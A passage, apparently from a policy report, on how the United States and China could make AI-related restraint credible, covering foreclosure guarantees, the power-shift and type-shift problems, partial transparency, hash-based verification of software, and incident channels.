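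Patell and Guest also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make the threatening act difficult or impossible, so the rival doesn't have to trust anyone's motives. They consider restraint measures such as hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities, respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that specify how a model should behave, and changes to the rules on who may use powerful systems or go to war. They treat some others, such as escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically, as speculative. Physical limits are probably the most convincing to a suspicious rival, but they are also the hardest for a state to accept, because it cannot reverse them when it feels threatened.

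Any such promise faces what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose that by breaking a promise and attacking a rival's vital interests today, the United States would gain 5 but lose 10 in reputation. The promise is believable for now because the loss exceeds the gain. If AI later raises the gain to 100, an aggressive government would break the promise and accept the loss. Knowing this, it could make the promise today and wait. Reputation is a particularly weak guarantee here because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries can punish the United States only if it still needs their cooperation afterwards.

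The type shift problem is that leaders' aims may change. The current government may be sincere, but it cannot guarantee what its successors will want, or what it might want itself once domination looks possible. If each of the next two changes of government has a 20 percent chance of bringing in aggressive leaders, the chance that both bring in restrained leaders is 64 percent. Nobody has held the kind of power that such AI might confer, so rivals have no record of how leaders behave with it and may assume the worst.

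These problems are most severe if the rival is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Patell and Guest reply that real governments are much less certain. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If, for example, the rival gives these three claims probabilities of 50, 50 and 40 percent, the threat as a whole has a probability of 10 percent. If the rival would attack only above 8 percent, the United States has to lower the last figure only from 40 to 30 percent, which brings the total to 7.5 percent. If the rival were already certain of the first two claims, the last figure would have to drop below 8 percent, and few signals could achieve that. A promise of restraint also has to last only until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength.

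A more political objection is that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that restraint serves the United States, because even a war it would probably win could be ruinous. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war. The restraint they propose would also let the United States keep its lead. This may not settle the matter, because a rival that is greedy in Glaser's sense may take restraint for weakness. The measures that look safest against both greedy and security-seeking rivals are those that remove a threat to the rival's survival without making allies easier to attack.

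### Objections to openness

Openness can make a military easier to defeat. If the United States tells China that US drones get lost in snow, China knows when to attack. Details of a model's design would also help with a white-box attack, in which the attacker uses knowledge of the model's inner workings to make it fail.

Transparency can reassure a rival that has overestimated the other side's lead, but it can also confirm a lead that the rival has reason to fear. Suppose Chinese planners believe that American software could find 40 percent of their mobile launchers. If the true figure is 10 percent, learning it would calm them. If it is 80 percent, they would disperse the launchers or keep them ready to launch at shorter notice. In the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, accurate information can also make a very close race more dangerous.

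Both objections are strong against full disclosure but much weaker against partial disclosure. A government can describe how it tests a system, who has to approve a strike and how it investigates accidents without publishing the results or the code. Scharre proposed a similar division for test procedures. This information helps a rival judge whether an incident was deliberate and whether it would fall behind by being cautious, but does little to help the rival fool the software. The 1972 naval agreement made much the same distinction, covering how ships should behave but not what they could do.

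The objection about verification is harder to answer. An inspector who counts the missiles in a silo can expect the same number the next day, but a drone's owner can replace its software hours after an inspection. As a partial remedy, a government could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, for each software version or test report. The hash reveals practically nothing about the file's contents, but if the government later shows the file to an investigator, the investigator can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file since. A match does not prove that the drone was running that version or that the test report was honest.

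Promises about conduct are often easier to check than promises about software. A rival can check whether a drone kept its distance, whether a warning arrived before the ship's own radar picked up the drone, and whether the same "malfunction" keeps happening in places useful to the drone's owner. Lonergan stresses that the 2026 arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and should not be judged as arms control. They can still work where both sides would lose from a mistake, since a government that does not want war gains nothing by hiding that its drone is out of control. They are much less suited to promises that a state would gain from breaking, such as a ban on software that finds missiles.

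Another limitation, according to Abiri, is that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would address haste more directly, but it would require much more agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke of minimum guardrails and on the same day promised not to allow strong regulation of the technology.

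States can take some useful steps without an agreement. China can harden its silos and move its submarines, so that it has less reason to fear American AI even if it still overestimates the technology. The United States can require a second, independent source before it acts on an intelligence report that a chatbot helped to write. It can also tell officers in advance how a rival may react to an exercise, which nobody did for the NATO officers running Able Archer. Either country can keep its AI experiments away from the computers that warn of nuclear attack. A state that takes these precautions is less likely to start a war by mistake, even if its rivals never notice them or do not believe in them.
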